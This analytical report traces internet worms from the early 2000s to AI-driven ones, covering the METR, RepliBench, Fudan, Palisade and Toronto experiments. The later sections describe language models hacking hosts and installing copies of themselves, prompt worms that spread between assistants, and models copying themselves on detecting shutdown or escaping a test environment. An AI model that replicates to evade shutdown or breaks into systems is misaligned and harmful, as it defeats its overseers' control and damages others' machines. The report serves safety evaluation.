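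The most serious objection is that a mixed network gives an attacker more ways in. A calculation in Geer's follow-up helps to explain why, although he used it to argue for mixed networks. If each of *y* machines in an organisation has a chance *x* of becoming infected, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*, the same formula as for several flaws. With 5,000 machines, this passes 50% once *x* reaches about 1 in 7,200. Geer assumed that one infected machine would then infect all the others, as it might if they all shared a flaw. But machines in the same organisation often trust one another, and an intruder who can use that trust does not need a shared flaw. In such a network, running many kinds of software mainly adds to the number of possible first victims.

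Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell, examined this problem for the US Air Force, which planned to put virtually identical software on all its new desktop computers. They held a workshop in October 2007, and its report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, sorts attacks by the kind of mistake they exploit:

- **Configuration attacks** exploit mistakes by the person who set up the machine. A monoculture helps here, because experts can prepare one set-up carefully and use it everywhere.
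- **Technology attacks** exploit errors in the software itself, as Slammer did. A monoculture makes these worse.
- **Trust attacks** exploit the access that machines give one another. Diversity makes these worse, because the attacker can choose the weakest machine as the way in.

The Morris worm had used all three, with its two software flaws, its password guessing and its abuse of trusted hosts.

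The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead with uniform desktops and to add diversity automatically. Software can randomly change where each copy of a program stores things in memory, so that an attack written for one copy usually crashes another instead of taking it over. Windows Vista already did this for the operating system. Randomization was only a partial defence, because some attacks still got through and a crash can be serious in a military system. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) brought the argument to a wider audience.

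Their advice depended on the belief that attackers most often got in through configuration mistakes. The workshop had no data on this, and its report acknowledges that researchers without access to classified information did not know how common each kind of attack was.

In later simulations, Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, found that diversity does not necessarily make a whole network safer, because the result depends heavily on how vulnerable the alternative programs are. It also depends partly on how many exploits the attacker has. For example, if all hosts run a program that leaves 5% of them vulnerable, and half switch to one that leaves 15% of its hosts vulnerable, a worm with an exploit for each program can infect 10% of all hosts, up from 5%. A worm with an exploit for only the first program can infect 2.5%.

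eWeek reported that a standing-room-only crowd of specialists backed Geer in a 2004 debate with Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist. But Geer wrote in 2005 that buyers had been in no great rush to diversify, and that the US Department of Homeland Security had ended up with more than 200,000 desktops, all running Microsoft software.

### The Witty worm

On the evening of 19 March 2004, a worm called Witty began infecting computers that ran certain firewall and intrusion-detection products from Internet Security Systems (ISS). Until then, people who ran unusual programs could conclude that they were fairly safe. Worms spread faster through common software, and attackers also prefer popular targets, according to CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University.

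Only about 12,000 hosts, or roughly one in 19,000, were vulnerable to the Witty worm. Shannon and Moore (2004) found in *The Spread of the Witty Worm* that it infected almost all of them within 45 minutes.

The growth equation explains how it could do this. With 12,000 vulnerable hosts among 4.3 billion possible addresses, about one random attempt in 360,000 finds a victim. Witty, like Slammer, sent single packets without waiting for replies, and at the peak an infected host sent 970 a second on average. At that rate a host finds a victim about every six minutes. Shannon and Moore saw 160 infected hosts after the first 30 seconds. From that start, the equation predicts that the worm would infect half of the population after about 26 minutes and 90% after about 40, which is close to what happened.

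How Witty spread so fast at first is still disputed. The worm infected 110 hosts in ten seconds, far more than random searching from a single host could explain, so Shannon and Moore concluded that the attacker had either prepared a list of vulnerable machines or broken into them beforehand. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) instead attributes the fast start to vulnerable sensors that inspected traffic meant for other machines. Such a sensor could catch the worm from a packet sent to any address it watched. The US Defense Department owned about a fifth of all Internet addresses and had many of these sensors, so one of the first random packets could easily have infected one. Shannon and Moore's calculation assumes that a host could catch the worm only through its own address, but Errata Security's figure for how many addresses the sensors watched is a guess. Under either explanation,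 the fast start saved the worm only about half an hour and did not change the number of hosts it could infect.

Witty's victims had all installed security software, but they had almost no time to update it. The security company eEye found the flaw on 8 March, and ISS disclosed it and released corrected versions of its products on 18 March. The worm appeared the next day, whereas Slammer's victims had had 185 days to update.

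Witty also overwrote random parts of each victim's hard disk until the machine crashed. Within 12 hours, half of the infected hosts had stopped sending traffic. Shannon and Moore believe the worm had wrecked most of these. The damage did little to limit Witty's spread, because the worm had already infected nearly every host it could. Shannon and Moore concluded that relying on users to learn about flaws and install patches had "failed spectacularly", and called for protection that did not depend on users.

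### Why large worms became rare

Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) list 17 major worms, based on a dataset by Tom Johansmeyer that runs to 2023. Thirteen appeared between 1999 and 2004, and four after that.

| Worm | Year | How it spread | Estimated hosts infected | Damaged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa | 1999 | Email | 100,000 | No |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | Email | 50 million | Yes |
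| Klez | 2001 | Email | 7 million | No |
| Code Red | 2001 | No user action | 360,000 | No |
| Nimda | 2001 | Email and no user action | over 1.3 million | No |
| SirCam | 2001 | Email | 2.3 million | Yes |
| SoBig | 2003 | Email | over 1 million | No |
| SQL Slammer | 2003 | No user action | over 75,000 | No |
| Swen | 2003 | Email | 1.5 million | No |
| Mimail | 2003 | Email | 21,000 | No |
| Yaha | 2003 | Email | unknown | No |
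| MyDoom | 2004 | Email | 500,000 | No |
| Sasser | 2004 | No user action | 500,000 to 1 million | No |
| Storm | 2007 | Email and deception | 1 to 50 million | No |
| Conficker | 2008 | No user action | 10 million | No |
| WannaCry | 2017 | No user action | 230,000 | Yes |
| NotPetya | 2017 | No user action | 670,000 | Yes |

The infection counts vary in quality. The 50 million infections reported for ILOVEYOU would be more than half of the 93 million hosts in the July 2000 survey. That survey missed many office computers, but 50 million still looks too high.

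The cost estimates are even less reliable. Johansmeyer included a worm only if it had affected a significant number of companies and a public source put the damage above $800 million. Most of those sources do not explain their figures, and many were news sites and consultancies that may have benefited from high estimates. The dataset puts SoBig at $65 billion and MyDoom at $67 billion, which Halstead and Righetti consider far too high. *CyberInsecurity* quoted an estimate for SoBig of nearly $30 billion, less than half the dataset's figure, from mi2g, a London security firm.

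The selection method also affects the count of worms, and the list omits both Witty and Blaster. If consultancies stopped publishing huge estimates after the mid-2000s, the list would show a decline even if worms had stayed as common. Halstead and Righetti found no sign that this bias changed over time, but they treat the dataset as only weak evidence of a real decline. They find better evidence in what software companies did.

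**Mail filtering** closed the route worms used most. Of the 13 worms up to 2004, nine spread by email alone, and Nimda also used it. A mail filter Microsoft introduced in 2003 was blocking more than 90% of unwanted mail by 2004, and Google now says its filters catch more than 99.9% of spam.

**Automatic patching** reduced the number of vulnerable hosts. In response to the worms, Microsoft began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003 and changed the default update settings of Windows XP in 2004. The share of users without an up-to-date system fell from 95% to 10%, so a worm using an already patched flaw would find victims less than a ninth as often. This alone would not have stopped Code Red. A host that found 1.8 victims an hour and stayed infected for a day would have infected 43 others before the change and more than four after it.

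**Default firewalls** made vulnerable computers harder for worms to reach. Before 2004, a Windows computer connected directly to the Internet usually accepted connections from unknown computers, often to programs its owner didn't know about. In August 2004, Microsoft released a major update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall by default. Home routers, which let several computers share one public address, had a similar effect. A machine behind either could still have a flaw, but a worm trying random addresses from outside could no longer reach it. Computers inside the same organisation often still accepted connections from one another.

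Writing a successful worm also took more work. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates by Calleja and colleagues of two person-weeks for ILOVEYOU, two person-months for Sasser and eight person-months for MyDoom. They put WannaCry and NotPetya at a person-year or more each, at a state's level of skill.

The decline may also reflect a change in what attackers wanted. A criminal who wanted to send spam or steal passwords had little reason to release a worm that crashed networks within minutes. Shannon and Moore warned in 2004 that botnets, networks of captured computers that an attacker controls remotely, could use the same flaws as worms while attracting far less attention. An attacker can also give a botnet new instructions later. Geer quoted an estimate from the security company Symantec that attackers were adding 30,000 computers a day to botnets, and calculated that they controlled about 15%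 of the world's desktop computers. This was an arithmetic mistake. He assumed that each machine stayed captured for 100 days and that there were 200 million in total, which gives three million captured computers, or 1.5%. That is still 40 times as many as Slammer infected.

### Conficker and Mirai

Conficker appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had patched the Windows flaw it used, and infected around ten million machines. Automatic updating and default firewalls had not removed the danger. Many victims were in organisations that delayed updates, or ran copies of Windows that did not receive them. Later versions also spread by guessing weak passwords and through USB drives, so the patch alone did not fully protect a network. Conficker's operators built a huge botnet but never launched a major attack with it, which Halstead and Righetti attribute to fear of prosecution.

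Mirai, which appeared in 2016, infected Internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers by logging in with factory-set user names and passwords, which most owners had never changed. It needed no software flaw of the usual kind. In the Air Force workshop's terms, this was a configuration attack. The danger was already public, because in 2012 an anonymous hacker had taken over 420,000 devices with default passwords or none and used them to map the Internet. Mirai infected roughly 600,000 devices at its peak. In October 2016, attackers used Mirai-infected devices to flood Dyn, a company that helped computers find websites by name, with traffic, making Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours.

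The improvements that had protected Windows computers did little for these devices. Many had no automatic updates, and they were often connected directly to the Internet with a login service that anyone could reach. Restarting a device removed Mirai from its memory, but another infected device could soon log in and reinfect it unless the owner also changed the password. On some models, the owner had no practical way to change the password.

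### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry and NotPetya, the two large worms of 2017, relied on an exploit developed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. The exploit was what Halstead and Righetti call elite, meaning that it needed no user action, gave the attacker high privileges and worked on widely used software. WannaCry struck on 12 May, 59 days after the patch, and NotPetya on 27 June, 105 days after it. Like Code Red and Slammer, both worms depended on people not having installed an existing patch.

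WannaCry encrypted the files on each infected machine and demanded payment for restoring them, apparently to raise money for North Korea. It infected about 230,000 machines, fewer than Code Red had on a much smaller Internet, but that number does not show how many were vulnerable. Each copy checked whether a particular web address existed and stopped if it did. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, noticed the address in the code and registered it, which halted the outbreak after about seven hours. Hutchins later argued that WannaCry had escaped before its creators were ready, based on other flaws in the code.

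In 2017, two major worms appeared within eleven weeks of the leak, which supports the idea that only a lack of good exploits had been holding worms back. But Halstead and Righetti attribute both worms to state-level attackers, so the episode is weaker evidence of what an individual could have done with the same exploit.

NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine that looked like ransomware but was designed to destroy data. The attackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used, so it entered their networks without searching the Internet for targets. It then spread to foreign companies with offices or partners in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk, and to companies in Russia. Halstead and Righetti put the total at about 670,000 machines.

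Inside a network, NotPetya used the leaked NSA exploit, but it also collected user names and passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others. Even a fully patched machine would accept these logins as genuine. In a company that had patched 95% of its computers, the exploit alone could have reached only the remaining 5%. If an administrator had recently logged in to one of those, the worm could have found a password that worked on all the others.

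This was the trust attack that Birman and Schneider had described ten years earlier. Patching the one flaw did not stop it, so a company also had to limit which accounts could log in to which machines and restrict connections between parts of its network.

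## First tests of AI models that copy themselves, 2023 to May 2026

NotPetya's programmers had worked out in advance every method it used inside a network. In 2023, researchers began to test whether a language model could plan and carry out its own move from one computer to another. They mainly wanted to know whether an AI system could keep itself running where its developer could not switch it off, and worms were a lesser concern.

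### Autonomous replication

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". They worked at METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. By their definition, a system has the ability to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

- make money, by honest work or by crime
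- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install its weights and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself
- recognise when a plan is failing and try another

Such a system could rent computers instead of breaking into them, whereas a worm takes over other people's computers. Kinniment and colleagues also did not require the system to steal its own weights from its developer, because they wanted a measure that would still apply if someone had already leaked the weights. Open-weight models would not need to steal their weights, because their developers publish them.

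Researchers built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and set them 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to retraining a small language model to handle longer texts. They chose tasks they thought were easier than replicating in the real world, so that an agent that failed most of them could not plausibly replicate. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One of the hardest was to obtain a student's university login with a deceptive email. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the email. The agent researched a different person with the student's name.

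METR concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate, but warned that its tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models. None of the 12 tasks required an agent to exploit a software flaw.

Two years later, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a much larger set of tests. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues) divides the ability to self-replicate into four areas: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of where they are stored, installing the model on new computers, and staying there for long periods. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups. Of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, scoring above 50% on 15 groups, and on nine at the hardest settings.

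The scoring was generous, since a model passed a task if any of ten attempts succeeded. A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would pass about half of such tasks, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is 0.52. Even so, Black and colleagues found no credible threat of self-replication at the time. The models could rent servers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that financial companies require and to keep copies running reliably.

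Scores had been rising quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* added that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate or that it would try.

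Some of the obstacles in RepliBench, such as paying for computers and passing identity checks, do not apply to a worm that runs on captured machines. RepliBench also tested skills separately, so it did not measure whether a model could break into a machine and then install itself there, as a worm must.

### The Fudan study

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested copying as one continuous task in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. At Fudan University in Shanghai, they connected 32 open-weight models to the same agent software and gave each system ten attempts. An attempt succeeded if a separate copy of the model and its software was running at the end and answered a greeting. They mostly left out closed models such as OpenAI's, because a copy of the agent would still depend on the company's server.

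Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, although the paper gives the number as nine in some places. The best two each succeeded in seven of ten attempts. A model with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in three. Ten attempts are too few to rule out a weak ability, since a system that succeeds one time in 20 would fail all ten 60% of the time.

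Pan and colleagues compared their result with tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in which stronger models had completed only a few of the steps. They suspected that the companies had not brought out their models' full abilities. Different tasks may also explain part of the gap. OpenAI's included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, while the Fudan team's instruction included the login details for the new machine.

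That machine was a container, a sealed-off part of the same physical server that behaves like a separate computer. The Fudan systems had to do only the last two steps in a worm's cycle, transferring a copy and starting it.

### Palisade's study of May 2026

Air, Volkov and colleagues published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* on 7 May 2026 for Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California. The study combined self-copying with a break-in.

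Each attempt began with an agent on one host and a second host running a web application with a single planted flaw. The instruction gave the agent the second host's address, but the agent had to find the flaw on its own, use it to obtain login details, take full control of the second host, and get a language model running there with its own agent software. An attempt succeeded if the newly installed model answered requests.

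The researchers asked Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to install copies of themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of Claude and GPT, so the researchers asked those models to install Qwen instead (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). The results below are for the first target and exclude attempts in which the model refused to take part.

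| Model carrying out the attack | Model installed | Attempts | Took control of the host | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 36 (100%) | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 37 (100%) | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 35 (97%) | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 45 (96%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 77 (91%) | 0 |
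| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 34 (94%) | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 47 | 30 (64%) | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 25 | 9 (36%) | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 31 | 25 (81%) | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 48 | 28 (58%) | 16 (33%) |

Three of the four Qwen models copied themselves, and no other model did. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, but it left Qwen3.5-122B on the captured host, so any further attack from there would have come from a model that succeeded in 19%. Opus 4.6 stayed on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic could have ended the attack by closing an account.

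The Claude and GPT models differed mainly in what they could do after breaking in. Opus 4 took control of the host in all 36 attempts but produced a working copy in only two. GPT-5 took control in 45 of 47 attempts and never got a model running. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Between the two, the share of attempts that ended with a working copy rose from 6% to 81%, entirely because the later model was much better at moving about 119 gigabytes of weights to an unfamiliar machine and running them there. That is ordinary system administration, so the improvement is only weak evidence that the models had become better attackers.

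Air and colleagues say that Qwen3.6-27B matches GPT-5.4, because both succeeded in 33% of attempts. The comparison is loose because, with so few attempts, the true rate for either could be from about 20% to 50%. Qwen3.6-27B probably also had the easier job, since it installed its own smaller set of weights, which run on one GPU, while GPT-5.4 installed a model that ran on two.

It matters more that a model of that size could finish the task at all. The GPU was an A100, a data-centre processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Air and colleagues expect the model to also run on consumer hardware, given its size, but did not test this.

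Some models refused often, GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82 attempts and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate falls to 15%, Qwen3.6-27B's to 27% and Opus 4.6's to 73%. Leaving refusals out makes sense in a test of ability, and METR had likewise overridden them in 2023. Refusals are also weak protection in an open-weight model, because someone with the weights can retrain the model not to refuse.

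Palisade's researchers told their agents to attack, but other experiments have tested whether models copy themselves without being told to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gave agents routine work on a cluster of computers, such as keeping a service running under heavy load, and recorded whether they started extra copies of themselves. Air and colleagues reported that more than half of the models did so under pressure. Pan and colleagues reported cases in which a model working on another task found signs that it was about to be shut down and copied itself. AISI, however, had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. Whether models copy themselves without instruction matters much less for a worm than for an AI system that might escape its developer, because whoever releases the worm supplies the instruction.

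### Copies that make further copies

To test whether the copies could attack other machines, Air and colleagues saved the state of hosts on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself, then started new attempts from those hosts against targets with different flaws. Excluding refusals, the copies succeeded in 10 of 114 attempts (9%) at the second step and 6 of 94 (6%) at the third.

At a 6% success rate, an infected host needs about 16 attempts to reach an *R*₀ of 1, the threshold for an outbreak to grow. At 33%, it needs three. Each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so an unmonitored host would have time for several attempts.

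A model that copies itself might not have enough targets, because each host must be reachable, have a flaw the model can exploit, and have enough GPU memory to run it. Air and colleagues think finding such hosts is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test whether a model could do it. The worm Guan and colleagues described the following month could also spread through hosts too weak to run a model.

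In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a host in Canada to hosts in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. Starting from a single instruction, it made the three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers had prepared all four machines and made sure each could find the next. They stopped the run after the third copy, which was still working.

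The distances matter little, because an attacker on the Internet can reach another continent as easily as the next room. The run is important because each copy launched the next attack itself, but one success does not show how often such a chain would work. In laboratory runs that also required each copy to launch the next attack, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 attempts.

### How soft the targets were

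Outside specialists objected that the test hosts were far easier to attack than a company's network. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, told the Guardian that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases" and that the outcome might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring (quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*). Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* made a similar point, and expected the transfer of such large files to look suspicious on a monitored network.

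Air and colleagues had conceded much of this in the paper. Each host had one easily exploited flaw and none of the usual defences, such as web traffic filters or intrusion detection software. Each application also stored the machine's own login details where anyone who exploited the flaw could read them. Real web applications rarely do this, so an attacker would normally need further steps to get from the application to the machine.

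Air and colleagues respond that the four kinds of flaw they planted appear regularly in real software, that models are getting better at breaking in anyway, and that the main contribution is the copying that follows. On monitoring, they argue that large transfers are routine where companies run AI models. They also cite figures showing that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, while a copy takes under an hour. That median covers intrusions of every kind, including many much quieter than this one would be.

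This answer fairly defends the copying results, but it limits what the success rates mean. Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is the product of a 97% chance of taking control and an 83% chance of finishing the job afterwards. If stronger defences cut the chance of taking control to 10%, the overall rate would fall to about 8%. The study cannot show what the real figure would be, because its first target was easy for every Claude and GPT model.

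Air and colleagues point to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as further evidence that models could break into harder systems. It had found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped from a closed test environment, but it had not copied its weights anywhere.

Palisade and its critics also disagreed about the danger. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told the Guardian that the world was close to a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called Palisade's system "a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that a model as powerful as Mythos needed too much hardware to spread that widely. He was more concerned about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks.

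The experiment matches that description more closely than it matches an AI escaping its developer. A rogue Claude or GPT would first have to copy its own weights off its developer's servers, which no agent in the study attempted. Someone who wants to release a worm can do so without this step by downloading an open-weight model.

Anthropic and OpenAI had meanwhile relaxed their rules on self-copying. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. According to Air and colleagues, the policy originally treated autonomous replication as a reason to require stricter safeguards. Anthropic reduced autonomous replication to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a list of abilities for research, where it no longer delays a model's release.

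### Prompts that spread between AI assistants

"AI worm" can also mean a prompt (text given to a language model) that spreads from one AI application to another, as Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated in 2024. The affected applications look up stored text, such as old messages, and pass it to a language model along with the user's request. If the stored text contains an attacker's instructions, the model may follow them and repeat the text in its output, where another application can pick it up. Air and colleagues mention this as a different kind of threat from a model that copies itself.

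In this case the model is both the victim and the carrier. The attacker writes the text in advance, just as the exploits in Code Red and Slammer were written in advance, and the model does not work out a new attack for each target. No model weights move between machines. The closest parallel among the early worms is ILOVEYOU, which spread when people opened an email attachment, except that here an AI assistant replaces the person.

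A self-spreading prompt can reach only applications that feed outside text to a language model, and developers can change how those applications handle the text. A company that used no AI assistants would be safe from such a prompt, but it could still be vulnerable to an agent like Palisade's, which attacked ordinary web applications with no AI in them.

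## The Toronto worm experiment of June 2026

Guan and colleagues published their experiment on 2 June 2026, less than four weeks after Palisade's study. Their worm started on one machine in a network with 33 other hosts and ran for a week without human help. Palisade's agent had been given the address of its target, but the Toronto worm had no map of the network or list of the hosts' flaws. In 15 week-long runs, it took over an average of 23.1 hosts and started a copy of itself on 20.4 of them.

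Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto, led the team, which included researchers from the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow. They wanted to test an assumption they saw in the policy debate, that small models anyone can download are too weak to be a serious threat.

### The test network

The hosts were virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on a shared physical server. Together they resembled a company's network, with 25 Linux servers and workstations, four Windows machines, and four small devices: a printer, a camera, a smart-home controller and an industrial sensor. Five of the Linux hosts represented machines with GPUs.

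The researchers gave every host at least one weakness that could lead to full control. By their inventory, 15 hosts had a flaw listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, including one with the Windows flaw that WannaCry had used. The other 18 had only mistakes of the kind owners and programmers make, such as default passwords, careless settings and errors in custom web applications. To enter five of the hosts, the worm first had to find a password that someone had reused from another machine.

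The hosts on the test network had no antivirus program, active firewall or intrusion detection software, and each could reach all the others. On at least two hosts, the worm started with an ordinary user's login and only had to gain administrator privileges. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a real network would mix vulnerable hosts with well-protected ones. Their experiment tested whether the worm could work out an attack for each host, not whether it could find rare vulnerable hosts or avoid detection.

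The researchers counted a host as taken over only if the worm gained administrator privileges. This test was stricter than necessary, since the worm could have copied itself with fewer privileges. They also inspected every host directly, because the worm could change its own code, which made its logs unreliable. The count of flaws identified is less certain, because a separate language model judged whether the worm's description of a flaw matched the one the researchers had planted.

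The worm's own model was an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. GPUs with that much memory are found in data centres and expensive workstations, although Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it* describes models of this kind as able to run on normal computers. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia, the main manufacturer, shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them with enough memory. Dividing the $472 billion of revenue they cite by their prices of $25,000 to $40,000 gives a slightly lower range, 12 to 19 million. Neither range is much help in estimating how many of those GPUs a worm could reach.

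### Where the reasoning took place

In the published design, infected hosts with a GPU run the model, and weaker hosts send queries to them. An infected camera would only send queries to a stronger machine and act on the answers, although Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology told Live Science that a camera "becomes a thinking node in the attack network".

In the 15 main runs, every copy of the worm did its reasoning on a shared pool of GPUs outside the test network, not on captured hosts. The team pooled the GPUs because it had 30 of them and wanted to carry out all the runs at once. The five "GPU hosts" had no GPUs during these runs. The pool stood in for machines that the worm was supposed to have captured earlier, somewhere else.

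Guan and colleagues tested the missing step separately. They attached real GPUs to the five hosts, gave the worm the administrator passwords, and checked whether it could install the model, get the model answering questions, and start a copy of the worm that used it. The worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Starting a copy on the same hosts without installing a model worked in 93.8% of attempts. With only 32 attempts, the true success rate for the full installation could be from about 50% to 80%.

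Together, the two results give a rough estimate of the computing power that captured machines could have supplied. In the main runs, the worm usually took over four of the five GPU hosts by the end of the week. If it then installed the model successfully 68.8% of the time, about three would have ended up running it. The shared pool gave each run the equivalent of two GPUs, so captured machines could plausibly have supplied as much, but only later. The pool was available from the first minute, while a worm that began with one GPU might have been held up for days. The researchers accept that their spreading times may be too short for this reason.

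The shared pool also weakens the researchers' strongest claim. They write that their results show "self-sustaining AI-driven cyber-threats are no longer theoretical", and that defenders cannot stop the worm by disabling any particular group of hosts. But every copy in the main runs depended on a pool that the laboratory owned, and reached it through the machine where the run began. Disconnecting that machine would have stopped all the reasoning. The experiment showed wide spread and the capture of computing power, but never both in the same run. Palisade had shown copies reasoning on the hosts they had captured, though only along a chain of three prepared machines.

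Using stolen computers is also supposed to reduce the attacker's cost for each new infection to zero, but this saves only about $16 to $33 per copy. Two GPUs running for a week use 336 hours of GPU time, which would cost $340 to $670 at the $1 to $2 an hour that Palisade gave for an A100, and that total is spread over 20.4 copies. The main advantage of captured GPUs is that no company can stop the attacker by closing an account.

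### What the worm achieved

| Stage | Hosts per run, on average | Share of the 33 hosts | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm identified the planted weakness | 31.3 | 95% | |
| Worm gained an administrator's powers | 23.1 | 70% | 74% |
| Worm started a copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% | 88% |

The worm took over 70% of the network, or 23.1 of its 33 hosts. The paper incorrectly gives the share as 73.8%, the most widely repeated figure from the experiment. That figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the number of hosts whose weakness the worm had identified. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeated it, and Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, rounded it to nearly three quarters of the machines. The Hacker News (2026) came closer by describing it as a share of the hosts that the worm had "actively targeted".

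In ten of the 15 runs, a set-up mistake left one host without a usable weakness, so the worm could have taken over at most 32 hosts. Allowing for this raises the share of hosts taken over from 70% to between 71% and 72%, though another correction partly cancels the increase.

The worm spread through an average of 5.1 generations of copies, and through seven in two runs. In a run the researchers call representative, it reached 27 hosts in five generations.

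### How retries made up for failures

Guan and colleagues found that a single attempt to take over a host succeeded 44% of the time. In about two thirds of the failed attempts, the model had found the weakness and chosen a suitable approach but then wrote faulty code. It did worst with web applications, Windows machines and hosts that needed a password from elsewhere.

A worm that can try again does not need a high success rate per attempt. The formula for a worm with several exploits also applies to repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 44% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success is 69% with two attempts and 90% with four. A language model's output varies, so a second copy attacking the same host may try something different. It may also have a password that another copy has since found.

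The worm's success rate varied widely between hosts. The 44% figure is close to the average of the 33 hosts' individual rates, which gives each host equal weight. The researchers' figures for each host add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%, which is lower because the worm made more attempts on the harder hosts. The table below groups the hosts by how often the worm took them over, leaving out the host affected by the set-up mistake.

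| Hosts | Attempts | Successes | Success per attempt | Share of runs in which the worm took over the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 easiest | 303 | 206 | 68% | 92% |
| 11 in between | 376 | 108 | 29% | 65% |
| 6 hardest | 310 | 19 | 6% | 21% |

Retries made the biggest difference on the 11 hosts in between. Only 29% of attempts on them succeeded, but by the end of the week the worm had taken over about two thirds of them, close to the 64% that the formula predicts for three attempts per host. Retries helped little on the six hardest hosts. The worm made almost a third of all its attempts on them and succeeded 19 times. It took over one of these hosts only once in 54 attempts. At that success rate, and with attempts as frequent as in the experiment, the worm would need about ten weeks for an even chance of taking over that host.

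In his newsletter *Import AI 467*, Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, multiplied the success rates for the separate stages and got about 37% for a complete attack, from finding the weakness to starting a copy, which is also an average over hosts. About 31% of the worm's actual attempts ended with a new copy. Clark calls the rate high enough to be concerning, but low enough that the experiment could serve as a test for future open-weight models.

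### Flaws newer than the model

Three of the 33 hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm took full control of these hosts in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%. The successes on the individual hosts were 13 of 27, 15 of 17 and 13 of 23.

The model could not have learned about these flaws in training. The researchers supplied published information about them during the runs, including public instructions for exploiting two of them. Goldman reports that the worm could read new warnings online in real time, but the test network had no connection to the Internet. The experiment showed that the worm could use such information once it was supplied, but did not test whether the worm could find the right information itself, or how soon after a flaw became public it could do so.

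The 61% is well above the worm's overall rate, but much of the difference comes from one host, where the worm succeeded in 15 of 17 attempts. That host's flaw has a public exploit that works almost every time, so the higher rate does not mean that new flaws are easier for the worm. None of the three flaws was a zero-day.

Attackers can exploit a new flaw quickly without a worm. According to The Hacker News, the security company Sysdig saw someone exploit one of the three flaws 9 hours and 41 minutes after it became public.

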